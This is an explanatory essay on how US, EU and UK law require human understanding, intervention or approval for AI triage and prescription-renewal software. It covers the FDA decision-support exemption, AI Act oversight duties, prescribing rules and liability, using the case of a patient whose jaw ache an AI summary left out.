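Utah had to suspend some of its rules before software could renew a prescription, because state law allows only licensed people to prescribe. Most other steps in an AI triage service need no such waiver. Laws on AI and medical devices mainly govern how companies design software and how staff can supervise it. Requirements for a person to approve an individual case usually come from much older rules about who may prescribe.

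People often speak of a legal duty of "human oversight" as if it were one thing, but a law can require that a human:

- is able to **understand** the output well enough to judge it
- is able to **intervene**, by overriding the output or stopping the system
- must **authorise** each case before anything happens to the patient.

A nurse with a stop button can intervene in conversations without having authorised them. Doctors can also sign renewals when they have no way to find out why the software proposed them.

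### The American exemption for decision support

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software for diagnosis or treatment normally counts as a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
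2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or gives that professional recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition concerns whether the doctor can understand the basis for a recommendation. FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works and how they tested it. The output should also identify missing information, and recommendations should be based on all material inputs. If the record omits the man's jaw ache and the software recommends renewing his tablets, his doctor can't properly review the basis for that recommendation.

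The condition concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible and does not oblige the doctor to read anything. A doctor who approves 200 renewals without reading them may be negligent, but the software does not lose its exemption as a result.

FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. It also warns that automation bias increases when people must act quickly. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can go unregulated, but it is regulated as a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. FDA makes a similar distinction between choosing a care pathway for chronic back pain and choosing one for acute back pain after an injury.

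The rule does not require a doctor to approve an urgent alert, so software can raise the alarm without waiting. The FDA considers a hurried doctor too weak a safeguard to replace regulation of the product, which fits the evidence that reviewers miss errors.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA did not define "time-critical", so the boundary is still vague. A message telling the man's doctor "possible angina, see today" is less urgent than a heart-attack alarm but more urgent than a ten-year risk score. The nearest example in the guidance is software that uses heart-tracing reports and blood tests to identify patients whose heart muscle may be short of blood. FDA regulates that software as a device, so a developer whose software reaches the same conclusion from symptoms should probably expect regulation too.

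The January guidance also relaxed some rules. Software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options does not strictly meet the third condition, but FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. At a public briefing in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials explained that urgency, which used to count under both the third and fourth conditions, now counts only under the fourth. None of this binds a court, and critics of the previous version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, said FDA had added conditions that were arguably not in the statute.

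### Advice to patients and prescribing by AI

An app that advises patients cannot use the exemption, because the third condition requires a professional user. FDA states that such software is a device, but it has long chosen not to enforce device rules for some low-risk patient software, including programs that use a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and when to see a professional. The man's app could therefore be a device in law and still reach him without FDA review.

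Federal law requires a prescription to come from a practitioner licensed to administer the drug, and the states decide whom to license. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* explains that state statutes on licensing, scope of practice and telehealth normally assume that only licensed humans prescribe, which is why Utah needed its waivers.

A state can't waive federal law, however. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. This gives the companies only limited protection, because a decision not to enforce the law doesn't make their conduct lawful, and the FDA could reverse it after a death or a change of leadership.

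The FDA may eventually regulate devices based on generative AI more directly. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, reports that an FDA discussion paper in August considered assessing these devices much as physicians are assessed. The FDA has so far not made this a rule.

### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies its main safety duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these by use, including software that classifies emergency calls, software that sets priorities for sending ambulances, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". A tool that sorts patients in an emergency department clearly belongs in the last group. An app for renewing prescriptions fits less obviously, but if it also decides whether a jaw ache needs an ambulance, its function is much the same as triage.

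Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

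These duties are to make understanding and intervention possible, and none requires anyone to approve each disposition. The same article does set such a rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Normally, nobody may act on a match from these systems until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The legislators could have required authorisation of each case in triage too, but did not.

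Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that assigned it to a junior administrator with no power to change a disposition would not comply, even if that person looked at every case.

None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for the uses in Annex III, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates are now:

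| Why the system is high-risk | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Its use appears in Annex III, as emergency triage does | 2 December 2027 |
| It is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that replaces its app's language model may well lose this exemption. The amendment also weakened a general duty on training, so organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI but must still take measures that support such knowledge.

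### European device and data-protection law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies to software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Such software is at least class IIa, so an independent body must assess it, and the class rises if a decision could lead to serious harm or death. AI software that needs this assessment is also high-risk under the AI Act. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives August 2028 as the date when the high-risk rules start to apply to medical devices.

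An emergency triage app can be a medical device and also fall under Annex III of the AI Act. The amended dates do not make it obvious which deadline applies to such an app, so a cautious developer would prepare for the earlier one, December 2027. The duties could also change, because the European Commission may now limit particular requirements of the Act where product law already gives equal protection.

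Device law doesn't require a human to approve each case either, but it does require the manufacturer to define the device's intended purpose and control its risks. If the instructions require a clinician to confirm every disposition, a clinic that removes this step is using the device outside its intended purpose and may take on responsibilities that would otherwise be the manufacturer's.

Data-protection law comes closer to requiring a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. For decisions based on health data, the main exceptions are the patient's explicit consent and a law that serves a substantial public interest. Refusing the man's tablets or closing his request could well count as significant. The law rarely distinguishes a real reviewer from a nominal one, but here European data-protection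 authorities have warned that organisations cannot avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the result.

### Device rules and NHS safety standards in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 still follow older European directives, under which much triage software falls into the lowest risk class. Manufacturers can declare that software in this class meets the rules, with no independent assessment. Northern Ireland follows the newer European regulation.

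In England, the NHS standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that put it into use. Both require a hazard log, a written safety case and a Clinical Safety Officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training.

For the man's app, one hazard might be that the record omits a symptom the patient mentioned in passing. The organisation has to estimate how likely and how harmful this is, then choose controls, such as a fixed question about pain on effort or a clinician who reads the original message. The Clinical Safety Officer approves the safety case, not individual patients' care. The standards do not require prior review, but if the safety case relies on it, the organisation needs evidence that the review works. If a reviewer approves summaries without reading them, both the decision and the safety case are wrong.

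Prescribing has a stricter rule. Under the Human Medicines Regulations 2012, a doctor or another qualified prescriber must sign a prescription, though the signature can be electronic. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, holds them responsible for every prescription they sign, including repeats of drugs that a colleague started. NHS prescribers can authorise a series of repeats for up to a year with one signature. British data-protection law also restricts significant decisions based on health data if they are made without "meaningful human involvement", a phrase that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced.

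### The man's prescription and his emergency advice

The table shows which duties each group of laws imposes.

| Law | Understand the output | Intervene | Authorise each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support | Yes, as a condition of the exemption | Not specified | No, but the software may only recommend |
| US prescribing and licensing law | Not specified | Not specified | Yes for prescriptions, unless a state waives its rules |
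| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from 2027 or 2028 | Yes, from 2027 or 2028 | Not for triage |
| EU and UK device law, NHS safety standards | Depends on the risk controls | Depends on the risk controls | Only if the risk controls rely on it |
| EU and UK data-protection law | The patient can ask for an explanation | The patient can ask for a human to step in | A human must take part in some significant decisions, with exceptions |
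| EU and UK medicines law | Not specified | Not specified | Yes for prescriptions |

Almost everywhere, then, software can prepare the man's renewal, but a qualified prescriber has to authorise it unless an arrangement like Utah's applies. EU law, too, defines a prescription as one issued by a member of a regulated health profession.

Suppose instead that the man's jaw starts to ache while he is sitting down. No law described here requires a human to approve a message telling him to call an ambulance. Article 14 would require that staff be able to understand and override the system, but the app could still warn him immediately.

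Mostly the same rules apply if the app tells him to rest and see a dentist. Device and AI law sort software by its purpose and possible harm. They have no specific requirement for a human decision when the software lowers a patient's urgency. A prescriber must sign for the tablets he has taken for years, but the advice that could keep him away from a doctor may need no signature. The prescriber's signature covers only the drug, not the closing of his request. A service that does only what the law requires could therefore have a human approve the prescription but nobody review the advice when the app misses his angina.

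### What the medical bodies want

The American Medical Association published a framework in August 2026 that keeps physicians central to patient care. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens that "physicians have to be in the loop" and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. In a *JAMA* opinion article the same week, however, former White House adviser Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors predicted that superior autonomous AI would be ready for some medical tasks by 2030 and argued that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse.

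Whyte replied that a diagnostic task is not the whole practice of medicine. This is a good argument for keeping doctors, but it does not show that a doctor should approve each of the software's outputs.

In October the AMA published the framework on AI agents that would make clinical authority depend on evidence, along with a fuller account of how it thinks the parties should share responsibility for decisions, actions and failures (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The association has an interest here, since patients sue its members. In 2024 it warned that making physicians liable for AI tools could discourage them from using the tools, TechTarget reported. Since 2019, AMA policy has been that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for failures and misdiagnoses, and that an organisation that forces clinicians to use a system should answer for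 harm the clinicians could not prevent.

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors. Akin's *Federation of State Medical Boards Outlines Guidelines for Physician's Use of AI* (2024) reports that the FSMB's 2024 policy made doctors responsible for how they used AI and for the outcome. Law360 noted that this applied even if a hospital had supplied the software.

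That policy was written for doctors who use AI as a tool. It gives little guidance when the software acts and no doctor sees the case, and in May 2026 the FSMB set up a workgroup on the problem. In December the federation called for tighter oversight and accountability for AI that delivers medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription. Landi (2026), in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*, describes this as a push for physician-level standards. The recommendations take effect only where state boards adopt them. Even then, boards cannot discipline software by suspending its licence, as they can with a doctor, because it has none. In *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, the AMA opposes licensing AI.

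### Who may be liable

Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so most of what follows applies general principles to new facts. If the man has a heart attack a week after his renewal and sues, he will usually have to show that someone fell below the required standard or supplied a defective product, and that earlier care would probably have prevented the harm.

**A clinician approved a wrong output.** The man's doctor signed after reading a summary that mentioned only the tablets. In a negligence claim, the court would ask whether a reasonable doctor would have relied on that summary. The doctor would point out that the summary contained no warning. The man's lawyer would reply that the man's own message was two sentences long and one click away. If the practice had hidden the message or allowed only 90 seconds for each case, that would strengthen the claim against the practice and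 weaken the one against the doctor. In English general practice a state scheme normally pays the compensation, but the doctor can still face the regulator.

The developer may also be liable, though the doctor's involvement can help its defence. American courts often hold that the maker of a drug or device has met its duty to warn if it adequately warned the doctor, because the doctor stands between the product and the patient. A developer could argue the same about its software. European law has become less favourable to developers. A new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A court can presume either point if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. In Britain, it is unsettled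 whether software on its own counts as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

If nobody reviewed the output, a court has no clinician's judgement to examine. The patient could sue the company that provided the service, the developer (which may be the same company) and the organisation that chose it. In the later phases of Utah's pilot, the physician whose name is on an unreviewed prescription would also be easy to sue. The pilot includes contractual malpractice cover for the AI's decisions, which makes an injured patient more likely to be paid, but Sheppard Mullin warns that the liability rules are not fully settled. Slides published by the State of Utah also list liability, supervision and scope of practice as unresolved.

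**A clinician overruled a correct output.** Suppose the protocol engine recommended same-day care, but the doctor took it for a false alarm and booked a routine appointment. Overruling software isn't negligent in itself, and the doctor may have had good reasons. But the record would show that the doctor received a correct warning and rejected it, which would be hard to explain. The developer would seem to be safe from liability, since the recommendation was correct. But if the same product wrote the summary that left out the jaw ache, the man could argue that this defect caused the doctor's mistake.

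These rules may add to automation bias by pushing clinicians towards agreeing with the software. A doctor can share the blame with the company for approving a wrong output, but bears it alone for overruling a correct one. A service can reduce this pressure by not treating every override as an error.

### Blame without control

Critics of human review argue that its real function can be to protect the company. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they hardly controlled, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A doctor with 200 summaries to approve in six hours did not design the summary, choose the caseload or decide to hide the patient's words, but the company can still point to the doctor's signature.

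In its *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), the American consumer group Public Citizen objects that clinicians remain professionally liable while AI health companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. The signatories add that injured patients may struggle to find out who is responsible. The letter cites concerns that some companies protect themselves through their contracts and that patients face obstacles to getting the records they would need.

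Defenders of human review reply that accountability needs a named person who answers to the patient and the regulator, and who has a reason to refuse when something looks wrong. If responsibility belongs only to "the system", each company can blame another, and the patient may get compensation without ever learning what happened.

The reply is right that someone must be named as responsible, but that doesn't mean it should be the last person to click. Whoever chose the caseload and the screen design had more control over whether the man's jaw ache was visible. England's safety standards offer a useful model, in which a named clinician, the Clinical Safety Officer, answers for the safety case. But the officer needs real authority, including the power to stop a launch, or the role only shifts blame from one person to another.

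A reviewer can fairly be held responsible for a case if he or she can see the patient's own words, has time to read them, and is free to refuse approval or call the patient. If any of these is missing, most of the responsibility should rest with the organisation that set up the review, and with the developer if its product hid the problem. Contracts between companies should not be able to shift that responsibility back to the reviewer. The patient also needs access to the original messages, the summary, the software version, and a record of what the reviewer opened and for how long. Without that record, a court can see that a doctor approved the man's tablets, but not whether the doctor was shown the sentence about the stairs.
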